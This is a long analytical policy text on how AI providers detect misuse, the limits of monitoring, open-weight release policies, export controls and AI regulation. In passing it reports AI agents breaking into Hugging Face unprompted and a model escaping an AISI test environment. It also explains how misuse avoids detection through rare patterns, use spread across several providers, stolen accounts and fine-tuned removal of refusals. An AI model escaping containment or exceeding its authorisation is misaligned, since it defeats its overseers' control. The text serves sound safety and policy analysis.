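The original system also arranges the clusters into a hierarchy for analysts to browse. An analyst who has read none of the messages and had never thought of a certain kind of scam might still learn that many people are asking for help with it.

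Clio's method is better suited to common abuses than to potential catastrophes, because its minimum cluster size protects privacy by hiding whatever is rare, and the worst misuse is likely to be rare. If somebody planning an attack has 20 conversations unlike anyone else's, their cluster falls below the minimum of 50 and is left out of the results. A lower minimum would reveal that person, but it would also reveal every customer who has an unusual illness or legal problem.

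Anthropic's more recent work on misuse preserves less of this anonymity. Guru and colleagues scored individual accounts but anonymised them before publication. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of hostile states and found about 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential. A search like this can find a single laboratory that Clio would hide, but investigators have to examine the work of many scientists who have done nothing wrong.

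### What AI companies have found

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) described a large extortion operation, a North Korean employment fraud, and ransomware sold by a criminal with only basic coding skills. Three months later, the company disclosed an espionage campaign by a suspected state-sponsored group, the same group that Guru and colleagues scored at 100. The attackers chose the goals, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, did most of the tactical work. It mapped networks, exploited a flaw in a public web server, used stolen credentials to move between systems, and decided what to probe next. People directed the final copying of the data. Anthropic's monitoring exposed the campaign but did not prevent the group from compromising government and critical-infrastructure targets in several countries.

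Among the 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues studied over a longer period, the share with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They think this reflects a real shift toward work inside networks that attackers have already entered, but acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. They chose these accounts because Anthropic knew enough about them to classify their techniques, so the percentages describe well-documented cases, which may differ from the other accounts Anthropic banned and from those it never noticed.

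Anthropic's September 2026 report covers nine months and seven kinds of harm. In the most serious espionage case, a group whose methods point to the Russian state targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. The group also stole over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. Its AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and rebuilt the malware until it went undetected. Anthropic says the cases are the most notable ones and are not typical, so they don't show how common misuse is.

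OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from 8 October 2026, describes two deceptive operations, one Russian and one Iranian. The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America whose local employees apparently did not know whom they worked for. OpenAI rated the operation 5, the second-highest level on its impact scale, because politicians in several countries had probably responded to it publicly. It was the first operation to reach that level since OpenAI began publishing such reports, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. The Iranian operation placed nearly 100 articles with about a dozen media outlets under seven invented names.

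ChatGPT was a small part of the Russian operation. KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the operators mostly used it to write reports to their superiors, and that AI-generated fakes were a minority of the work. In one scheme, they impersonated an education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events about a controversial Ukrainian nationalist, which they could have done without AI. The internal reports gave OpenAI an unusually full view of the operation, but they were unreliable because OpenAI could not confirm all the claims and the operators had also asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for.

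What criminals tell a chatbot is better evidence of what they are attempting than of how much harm they have done. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) describes a dating scam that targeted Indonesian men. Its operators claimed to take in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify the figure, and criminals may exaggerate to impress their bosses.

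### What outsiders have found

Security firms monitor the computers under attack instead of the model. On 29 October 2026 the American firm CrowdStrike reported that a China-linked group it calls Vapor Panda had attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days. The group ran ARTEX, a publicly available hacking scaffold, mainly on a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) reports that a human operator steered the attacks and that the system could issue more than 1,500 commands an hour, compared with at most 40 for a person at a keyboard.

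The number of successful attacks is less certain. CrowdStrike counted about 140 organisations as compromised, including cases in which it had only moderate confidence. It confirmed further activity by the attackers, such as installing a backdoor, at nine organisations. CrowdStrike also has a commercial interest, since its advice, as summarised in The National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed*, includes installing detection software of the kind it sells. Its basic finding is still credible, because it recovered transcripts of the operator's instructions and Microsoft separately identified ARTEX in attacks by another China-linked group.

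Google's threat researchers have also seen several groups, including extortionists, use ARTEX since late August. In one sequence, ARTEX generated 27 events in 23 seconds. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that one of the researchers, Rohit Nambiar, called the campaign a warning shot from unsophisticated attackers and saw no evidence yet of hacking without any human involvement. He may be right about deliberate attacks, but OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face in July without anyone telling them to.

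Defenders watching victims' networks can detect attacks whichever model the attackers use, even one they run on their own machines, where no provider can see it. But defenders often can't identify the model. Vapor Panda used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, has the same difficulty, according to The Straits Times' *China's hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say*. TeamT5 says that Chinese state-affiliated groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI. Without knowing which models the groups used, nobody can say how much of the increase any one developer could have prevented.

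Evidence of misuse may also influence how developers build models. Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of new models in the month after CrowdStrike's report, according to Bloomberg reporters Ding and Anderson. The reporters link the change mainly to a Chinese government proposal to ban exports of such technology, so CrowdStrike's findings may have had little effect.

### Harm before detection

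Monitoring can stop a harm that builds up slowly. The Iranian articles appeared between July 2025 and October 2026. Similarly, a scam that runs for months will have fewer victims if the provider cuts it off halfway through. A break-in leaves much less time. In one of Anthropic's cases, an attacker went from a stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A review team that responded the next morning would have been too late to protect that company, though it might still have protected the attacker's later targets.

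Catastrophic attacks differ in how much time they leave a provider to detect them. Somebody preparing a biological weapon would probably need months of laboratory work, which gives the provider more chances to notice. One researcher working on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks before Anthropic closed the account. A cyberattack on a power grid might take as long to prepare, or it might begin and end within a day. Monitoring alone is a poor defence against harm that is both fast and irreversible, so the provider also needs safeguards that act before the model answers.

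A stolen account delays detection further, because the attacker's activity appears under an honest customer's name. The account's good history, which normally helps reviewers clear innocent people, also helps hide the attacker. In the ShinyHunters case, attackers used a key to Claude stolen from one victim to attack other organisations for about three weeks. Another hacking campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys.

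Large operations can also replace the accounts they lose. Anthropic accuses the Chinese company Alibaba of using Claude's answers to train its own models, and counts more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, the traffic soon moved to a second pool. The accusation concerns a competitor and rests on Anthropic's own analysis, but if the figures are right, prohibited use on this scale can continue for months after the provider starts closing accounts.

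### Use spread over several providers

The calculation for three flags applies only if one company sees all three. If an attacker sends one suspicious request to each of three providers, each provider sees a single flag and estimates a 1% chance of malice. If the providers pooled their flags, they would estimate 99%, again assuming the flags are independent.

Many operations already use several models. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversation and other companies' models for suggested replies and pictures. Infobae's *OpenAI revela los usos indebidos de ChatGPT* (2026) describes an operation linked to Chinese police that used ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen, Alibaba's model family. ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, but the user later asked for help with status reports on it. OpenAI could tell from those reports that the campaign had gone ahead without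 its help, but a provider that only counted refusals would have missed this and recorded the refusal as a success.

Strong safeguards on one model may also push misuse toward others. Anthropic says that the Chinese developer Zhipu stopped trying to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable and switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's model because it judged their safeguards weaker. The number of accounts misusing Anthropic's best-protected product might therefore fall while misuse across the industry stayed the same.

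AI companies can share what they find, and both the dating-app and virus-research investigations ended with warnings to other companies. Sharing the names of confirmed offenders is fairly easy to justify. But to combine single flags from different companies, they would have to exchange data about thousands of people who had each been flagged once, nearly all of them innocent.

### Privacy, and companies that report on themselves

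Customers have good reasons to object to monitoring by a provider. Lawyers and doctors handle other people's secrets, and companies do not want outsiders to read unreleased code. Some providers therefore offer services that keep no record of requests. The platform in the virus-research case used such a service, and Anthropic now argues that it needs to retain some data to offer advanced biology capabilities safely.

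The September report also shows how much a provider can learn. Anthropic says that Moonshot secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude. An engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company believed he was using Moonshot's own model, but his requests exposed internal code and working passwords to Anthropic. He had never agreed to monitoring by an American company. A reasonable compromise might be to keep records for a limited time, let staff open them only after a flag, and require longer retention for the few capabilities that could cause the most serious harm. Some ordinary customers would still be under more scrutiny than they would like.

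Providers also choose which cases to publish, and they have their own interests. In June 2026, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* exposed accounts, probably Chinese, that generated comments blaming AI data centres for higher electricity prices. The accounts may well have been deceptive, but OpenAI depends on data centres and benefits if the public associates that complaint with foreign propaganda. A company may also prefer to publish cases it handled well. Outsiders have little to check a report against when, as in OpenAI's October report, the company does not disclose how many accounts were involved.

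Such reports would be more useful if they included how many accounts the company reviewed and suspended, how long the misuse lasted before anyone noticed, and how many suspensions the company reversed on appeal. An outside auditor could check these figures without publishing any customer's conversations.

### Duties to report

Governments have begun to require some incident reporting. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, which it classes as posing systemic risk, to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The voluntary Code of Practice sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. California's SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office, and 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.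 New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report.

These laws deal mostly with severe events. California's definition mainly covers catastrophic harm, deaths or injuries that follow the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over it, and models that deceive their developers in dangerous ways. Scams, covert influence campaigns and most data thefts would probably fall outside it. The public will therefore still depend on voluntary reports for much of what it knows about everyday misuse. A company also cannot report what it has not detected, so a short reporting deadline does little good if detection takes months.

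*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O’Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposes an earlier warning. The idea comes from software security, where somebody who finds a flaw tells those who can fix it before telling the public. Under the proposed scheme, an AI developer or independent researcher who discovered a dangerous capability would report it to a government coordinator. The coordinator would pass important reports to the agencies and companies best placed to respond. For example, if a developer found before release that a model could break into a certain kind of industrial system, the operators of those systems could use the same capability to find and repair their weaknesses.

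The proposal covers what a model can do, so nobody has to wait for an attack before reporting a danger. But it depends on a clear definition of a dual-use capability, and many of the experts O'Brien, Ee and colleagues interviewed thought the existing definitions were too vague. Companies afraid of liability might then report everything and overwhelm the coordinator, or report too little because they doubted the law would protect them. The proposal was also designed only for the United States, so the coordinator might not learn about a capability that a Chinese developer discovered first.

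### What it means when monitoring finds nothing

Anthropic reports no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models in the nine months to August 2026, apart from one case of unauthorised copying. This is encouraging, and Zhipu's retreat suggests that the safeguards helped. But the public had access to Fable for little more than two of those months, and Anthropic gave the Mythos models only to selected organisations. Some misuse may also have gone undetected.

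A short calculation shows how much a provider can conclude from an absence of cases. Suppose a share p of accounts is malicious, the provider detects each one with probability d, and it has N accounts. The chance that it finds none is

(1 − pd)ᴺ

The highest rate still compatible with finding none, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that makes this chance 5%. That gives approximately

p = 3 ÷ (N × d)

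If a provider has a million accounts, perfect detection, and finds no malicious accounts, it can rule out a misuse rate above about 3 per million. If it detects only one malicious account in ten, the limit rises to 30 per million, so 30 people could be misusing the model without the provider finding any of them.

A limit of 30 per million would be very good for ordinary fraud, but it is of very little use for judging the risk of catastrophe, because a single successful attack could be enough. Suppose a provider has 1 billion accounts, ten of which belong to people planning a mass-casualty attack, and it has a one-in-ten chance of detecting each of them. It would miss all ten about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

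The weakest part of the calculation is d, because a provider cannot learn how many attackers it misses by counting those it catches. It could hire testers to pose as attackers and measure how many its staff catch. But the most skilled attackers would probably be harder to catch than the testers, and a reliable estimate matters most for them.

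## Open-weight models

A provider that hosts a model and fails to notice an attacker at first can still close the attacker's account later or tighten a filter for everyone. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up both options. Anyone can download the files, run them on their own computers and pass them on, so the developer can no longer vet users or monitor what they do. It has to rely on what it learned about the model before release.

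Developers also cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that turned out after release to be able to produce child sexual abuse material. The official copy has since disappeared, but other copies still circulate widely.

A mistake therefore does more damage when the weights are public. Suppose testers overlook a capability that causes $2 million of damage a month. On a hosted service, the provider notices and fixes the problem after one month. With open weights, the damage continues until outside defences can contain it, say after 24 months, and reaches $48 million. A 10% chance of such an oversight means an expected loss of $200,000 on the hosted service. To keep the expected loss that low with open weights, the developer would have to cut the chance to about 0.4%. The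 same test results may justify hosting a model but not publishing its weights.

### Testing what others can turn the model into

The filters on a hosted product usually run on the provider's servers, so a downloaded copy doesn't have them. Trained refusals are part of the weights, but users can remove them by fine-tuning.

DeepSeek, which publishes its models' weights, ran its own safety tests in 2025. Parameter, a news site, reports that its R1 and V3 models scored slightly above average for safety in a comparison that included OpenAI and Anthropic models. However, DeepSeek judged R1 "relatively unsafe" without additional risk controls. An assessment of the hosted chatbot would therefore have overstated the safety of the downloadable model.

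Testers who want an upper bound on what an open-weight model can do need to switch off the filters, fine-tune away the refusals, and try to restore any knowledge the developer removed. Developers can afford to run attacks like those in *Deep Ignorance*, and so can many attackers.

They also need a margin for tools that do not exist yet. Weights published in January will still be available to someone who writes a better scaffold the following year, and the developer cannot respond by closing accounts or limiting token budgets. The attackers CrowdStrike caught had combined a DeepSeek model with a publicly available hacking scaffold.

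### DeepSeek's release policy

Chinese developers have published few safety tests. The Bulgarian news report *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* cites an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published safety results for only 3.6% (about 31) of 857 models from nine leading Chinese companies. Some companies may have tested more than they disclosed. In September 2025, the South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says* reported that DeepSeek had run these evaluations internally.

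On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a summary of its policy on systemic risks. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over AI. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) explains that approval to offer a model through DeepSeek's website or API does not authorise publishing its weights. DeepSeek writes that the question is usually through which channel and on what terms to release a model, and rarely whether to release it.

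DeepSeek rates each model separately in each risk area, by comparing it with other companies' models. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* and TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describe three levels:

| Level | Ability in the risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety evaluations |
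| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | Analyse the risk against DeepSeek's red lines, apply strict mitigations, obtain approval and consider a staged release |
| L3 | At or above the global frontier | Show, and document internally, a sufficient safety margin between the remaining risk and the red line |

Every model considered for publication must be tested without the hosted service's safeguards. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026), DeepSeek tests what a model can do, what it tends to do, and how well the mitigations work. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the company may pause the release, substitute another version, or remove the dangerous capability.

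The L1 rule applies the logic of marginal risk, since an attacker who can already download a stronger model gains little from a weaker one. But another developer's release can change a model's level. Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 60 on a hacking test and the best closed model scores 85. A DeepSeek model that scores 70 is at L2. If a careless rival then releases an open-weight model that scores 80, DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and no longer needs the committee's approval. OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021 would not shift in this way.

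L3 may rarely apply to DeepSeek's models, because open-weight models have generally trailed the best closed ones by some months. DeepSeek's models would mostly be at L1 or L2 unless one was unusually strong in a particular area, so much depends on how strictly DeepSeek applies the L2 conditions.

Outsiders will find this hard to check. DeepSeek says its red lines rest mainly on expert judgment and on an international discussion that is only beginning, and it documents the L3 safety margin internally. 刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that releases at L2 and above need approval from an ethics committee of at least seven people, drawn from DeepSeek's management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Outside experts join only when needed. Other companies' thresholds have the same self-grading problems, but a wrong decision to publish weights is harder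 to correct.

### Models with reduced hacking ability

Other Chinese developers have begun to change or withhold models because of their hacking abilities. Moonshot announced its Kimi K3.1 Pro the week after China proposed new export controls. It said it had removed cyber-related data from the model's training text and from the practice environments used in reinforcement learning, or trial-and-error training. It kept the data for general coding. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November. Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without publishing its weights, as Ding and Anderson report.

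The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the risk-reduction measures. Nobody had independently verified these results when Moonshot announced them.

The comparison resembles the missing experiment on whether developers can separate flaw-finding from ordinary programming. It suggests that they can to some extent, though a fair test would also need both versions' scores on ordinary programming. The effect was modest. If the score is the share of tasks completed, the filtered version failed twice as often as the other version but still completed four tasks in five.

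How much this would hinder an attacker depends on the attack. If it requires five such tasks in a row, with one attempt at each and independent results, filtering lowers the chance of success from about 61% (0.905⁵) to 35% (0.81⁵). But an attacker who runs the model on his own machines can often try again. With three independent attempts at each task, the filtered version would succeed at all five about 97% of the time. Filtering is therefore more useful against attacks in which a failed attempt alerts the victim. An attacker can also fine-tune the model on hacking material to recover some of what Moonshot removed.

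K3.1 Pro also did better on the test than its predecessor. Moonshot says it aims not to publish weights that would extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It could still publish an open-weight model that hacks better than earlier ones, as long as some closed model is better still. The earlier Kimi K3 broke out of a testing environment at AISI, though it did not try to attack other companies' websites. Researchers said at the time that the test showed a lack of cybersecurity controls.

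Z.AI, another Chinese developer, took a different precaution with GLM-5.3. Before publishing the weights in August, it carried out security reviews and alerted organisations to vulnerabilities in their systems. The model kept its abilities, but those organisations had a chance to fix the vulnerabilities before attackers could download the model.

### The case for publishing weights

Moonshot argues that open-weight models improve security by letting more organisations inspect and repair their own software, including older systems that get little attention. This is a good answer to a weakness of tiered access. A clinic whose software came from a local contractor may never qualify for a restricted programme, but the contractor could download a model and examine the code if they had the skill and hardware to use it. However, an attacker could examine the same code with the same model.

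Open weights also make independent scrutiny easier. A researcher can fine-tune the model, examine its internals and publish the results without the developer's permission. Others can repeat the work on the same weights, whereas a hosted product may have changed by then. O'Brien and colleagues could measure how well their filtering withstood tampering because they had full access to the models' weights. Closed developers can grant similar access, as OpenAI has begun to do for selected assessors, but they choose who receives it.

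Users also gain some independence. A hospital or law firm can run the model on its own computers without sending confidential records to a provider. A government also cannot switch off a downloaded copy the way the US government in effect switched off Fable 5. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) describes start-ups and research institutions around the world that depend on China's open models and would suffer if Beijing stopped supplying them.

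These benefits are large for ordinary models and justify publishing most of them. They are a weaker argument for publishing a model that could help someone cause mass casualties, because outside researchers can study such a model under controlled access, and few of its other users need that ability.

### China's draft export rules

China's leaders have encouraged open models while insisting on control. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that in a July speech Xi Jinping called for openness and, in his next point, for AI to be secure and controllable. In Webster's reading, the government sees the tension between these goals but insists on both.

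On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed 40 additions to its catalogue of export-controlled technologies, many of them related to AI. It would ban the export of 14 and require licences for the other 26. Some of the AI entries are defined by what the technology does. The draft would ban the export of AI technology that generates or alters malware, and require licences for tools that help find software vulnerabilities. Defenders need those tools too, so licensing officials would have to separate good uses from bad ones.

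The entry for large models depends on size and standing instead. According to ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, it would require a licence to export the weights and other core technology of a model that meets any one of three conditions:

- **Training compute:** at least 10²⁶ operations. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese training runs have used about a fifth of that.
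- **Size:** at least 2 trillion parameters. Four Chinese models had reached this by October, including Kimi K3.
- **Standing:** a place in the global top ten in a mainstream ranking, whether for overall performance, specialised ability, volume of use, safety or training efficiency.

None of the three directly measures danger. A developer can stay below the size limit by building a slightly smaller model, and a harmless model could qualify because it is popular or cheap to train. The draft does not name a ranking body. If five organisations each ranked models on all five criteria, they would fill up to 250 top-ten places, though often with the same models.

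The draft is less clear about what counts as an export. An interim rule, which took effect immediately, requires Chinese companies to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it to someone abroad, or let a foreign entity take control of its owner. The ministry can add other cases. Publishing weights doesn't fit these categories well, because the developer has no particular buyer and often no contract. But the registration form includes a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open releases.

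Technology that is already public is exempt, so a developer has an incentive to publish a large model before the rules become final. Moonshot described K3.1 Pro as a 3-trillion-parameter-class model, well above the proposed limit, and planned to publish its weights by 4 November, while the ministry was still taking comments. The exemption also reflects how little controls can do about weights that are already public.

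### Where US export controls can still act

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) starts from the same loss of control and argues that export controls can still work, "but only at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is a stage that the activity must pass through and that authorities can reach.

The EAR mostly exempt what is already public, so the obvious remaining targets for regulation are a model's weights before publication and the computing power needed to train or run it.

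Requiring a licence before publication could stop an American developer from releasing a model, but not a Chinese one. Controls on chips can also affect Chinese developers, because they have less computing power than American ones. They have still produced strong open-weight models with training runs well below 10²⁶ operations, so a shortage of chips may delay a capability without preventing it.

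Computing power also limits who can run the largest models. At one byte per parameter, a 3-trillion-parameter model occupies about 3 terabytes of memory, far more than a single AI chip holds. Many users would have to rent the hardware, and the cloud company could check who they were. This control is less effective against states and well-funded criminals with their own machines, and it will weaken as developers fit the same abilities into smaller models.

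### How much time a restriction buys

Keeping one model closed limits access to a capability only until another developer matches it and publishes the weights. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In July AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months on cybersecurity tasks. If GPT-6 Astra follows this pattern, an open-weight model should match its hacking abilities between January and April 2027.

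That forecast is rough. A lag measured in the past may lengthen if Chinese developers keep reducing their models' hacking abilities or withholding weights. It could also shorten, for example if someone steals a closed model's weights. Defenders may have more time than the lag between releases if the first developer shares its findings with them before releasing its model.

In *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse*, Toner (2025) argues that governments should prepare during the "adaptation buffer", the time between one company reaching a capability and that capability becoming widespread. Once one company has reached it, others can usually do so more cheaply, so a lasting ban would need increasingly intrusive controls over more and more people. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) make a similar case in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, recommending measures that avoid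 a harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage. Against ransomware, for instance, police can pursue the gangs, and a hospital can repair its software and restore its records from backups.

The export order of June 2026 lasted 18 days, or about 15% of a four-month lead, and for most of that time it also kept Mythos 5 from the defenders who were using it to find flaws. A restriction that keeps attackers out while letting defenders work makes much better use of the lead.

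### What four months are enough for

Software repairs can make some use of a short lead. Suppose selected defenders receive a model 120 days before attackers get an equivalent one. They spend 30 days finding flaws and 30 days writing and testing repairs, which leaves 60 days for users to install them. With a seven-month lead, users have about 150 days. The share of machines still unrepaired when attackers get the model depends on how quickly users update:

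| Time for half the remaining machines to update | Unrepaired after a 4-month lead | Unrepaired after a 7-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 12.5% | 0.6% |
| 60 days | 50% | 18% |
| 180 days | 79% | 56% |

Four months may be enough for a web browser that updates itself, but not for hospital equipment that technicians have to take out of service to update. Software fixes can also help attackers, who may compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw, then attack machines without the update.

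The table covers only the flaws that defenders find. If they find 80% of the flaws an attacker could find with the same model, and machines update at the fastest rate in the table, about 30% of the possible openings remain after four months (1 − 0.8 × 0.875). Three more months reduce this only to about 20%, because by then nearly all the remaining openings are flaws the defenders missed. At that point, giving the model to more defenders would help more than extending the lead.

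Biological defences take longer. The first COVID-19 vaccines took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to authorisation, despite an enormous effort, and manufacturing and distributing them took longer still. Nobody can finish a vaccine in advance against a virus that an attacker has yet to choose. Four months might be enough for DNA suppliers to add known dangerous sequences to their screening, or for a government to buy more masks, but not to build vaccine factories or improve the ventilation in most public buildings.

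If a defence takes 24 months to build and the lead is four months, work on it has to start 20 months before any model reaches the dangerous capability. Governments would have to act on forecasts, some of which would be wrong. Better ventilation and faster vaccine production are still good investments, because they also protect people against natural outbreaks.

A developer therefore has reason to be more cautious about publishing a model with dangerous biological abilities than one with comparable hacking abilities. Filtering out the biological abilities may also be a smaller loss to other users than filtering out the hacking abilities.

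## What a law should attach to: models, uses or developers

A developer may have good reason to be cautious and still release a dangerous model, because most of the harm would fall on other people. Legislatures can require precautions, but they have to define both a trigger and a duty. The trigger is the fact that brings somebody under the law, such as having trained a very large model. The duty is what that person must do, such as publish a safety plan, hire an auditor or pay for damage.

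Two Californian bills show why it helps to separate a law's trigger from the duty it imposes. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, and SB 53 became law a year later. Both triggers start from models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the duties differ. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or damage above $500 million, and the state's attorney general could have sued them for damages. SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish and report information, and the law firm Latham & Watkins notes that it does not make them liable for downstream harm. Someone could therefore accept SB 1047's trigger but think its duty too heavy, or support the duty but think the trigger would cover the wrong models.

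A trigger can be a fact about a model, a use or a developer. Each has serious defenders.

### Models: counting the operations used in training

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* (Bullock et al., 2024) explains why legislators chose it as a proxy for danger. More compute has tended to produce more capable models, outsiders can verify the figure, and a developer can estimate it before training starts. The developer therefore knows early whether the law will apply, whereas nobody can test a model's capabilities until it exists. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) adds that huge training runs need scarce chips and a lot of energy, so regulators could find the few rich companies planning one and leave everyone else alone.

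The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The provider must then evaluate and reduce that risk. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute as posing systemic risk, after considering factors such as its test scores and number of users.

California's SB 1047 at first guarded against missing capable models, and later against covering ordinary ones. The version that the state senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and any model likely to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. The final version dropped the performance clause and covered a new model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million, so that cheaper chips would not gradually bring ordinary models under the law.

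Suppose the price of computation falls by 30% a year, and the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every year. After three years, a training run of 10²⁶ operations that used to cost $100 million costs about $34 million, and an efficient developer can reach the same ability with about 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations. A rule based only on a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would miss the efficient developer's model but cover a wasteful developer's model that is no more capable. The May version of SB 1047 would have covered both models, and the final version neither.

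OpenAI's o1, released in the month of the veto, is an example of the problem. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason before answering, and it performed better when it had more computation for that reasoning. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that o1-mini was almost certainly below SB 1047's threshold. OpenAI has not published o1-mini's training compute, so they infer this from Microsoft research that put the model at about 100 billion parameters, an estimate they concede could be wrong.

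A rough calculation supports them. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, and Caputo puts the training text of leading models at around 15 trillion tokens. If o1-mini was typical in this respect, its main training run took

6 × 100 billion × 15 trillion = 9 × 10²⁴ operations,

which is less than a tenth of SB 1047's line and just below the EU's. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite estimates that later training, including reinforcement learning, takes 10% to 20% of a model's total training compute. Including it would raise o1-mini's total to between 1.0 and 1.1 × 10²⁵, at or slightly above the EU's line. Whether the EU presumption applied to such a model could therefore depend on which stages of training somebody counted.

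Inference compute does not count as training compute. A further question is whether to count the compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training text written by another model. A developer might use 10²⁵ operations to generate text with a large model and then train a small one on it with 5 × 10²⁴. The small model is above the EU's threshold if the compute used to generate the text counts, and below it if not. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise the same question about training runs that fail and restart, and about models that keep learning after release. They think such questions have answers, but expect states to choose different ones and developers to exploit the differences.

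SB 53 partly settles which computation counts. Its definition, as reproduced in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, but does not mention the computation used to make synthetic data. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, New York's RAISE Act, as first signed, covered frontier models and also models distilled from them, if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute. That clause would not have covered a small but capable model whose developer had found a better way to train it.

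A law could avoid proxies by applying only when a model has dangerous capabilities, as Executive Order 14409's voluntary testing scheme does. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that developers would then have a reason not to look for such capabilities, because finding one would bring them under the law. SB 53 largely avoids this problem because it covers large developers whatever their tests show, and requires them to define capability thresholds and assess their models against those thresholds.

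### Uses: regulating what people do with AI

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) begins its case for regulating uses with how officials learned to assess AI. Older systems mostly did one defined task, such as predicting whether a borrower would repay a loan. An assessor could test the system's predictions against a set-aside sample of past loans with known outcomes, and another assessor could repeat the check. A general-purpose model has no single task to check, and its inputs are almost unlimited.

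Wang and colleagues argue that rules for general-purpose models end up "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". The same model may write children's stories, draft legal documents and help to choose employees, where the risks are, respectively, unsuitable content, invented citations and discrimination. These uses have little in common beyond the model's size and training compute, which are poor guides to any of the three risks. Rules that suit narrow models can also fit general-purpose ones badly. A New Mexico bill, HB 60, would require disclosure of the "factors in the data" behind an AI system's output. This makes sense for a loan model with a list of inputs such as income and debt, but not for a model that has learned from much of the internet.

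Rules that target a technology can also push developers toward a different technique with the same risks. Wang and colleagues give the example of EU rules on genetically modified crops, which covered plants altered by one method of combining DNA. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and fell outside the rules, although the resulting crops may be just as risky or more so. A compute limit could similarly encourage developers to use methods that need less training.

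Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2024), objects on grounds of fairness and competition to holding the creators of general-purpose models liable for misuse. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, he thinks creators cannot rule out misuse. He argues that if they were liable for it, only big companies with well-funded legal teams could afford to build such models. He would instead regulate high-risk applications in areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure.

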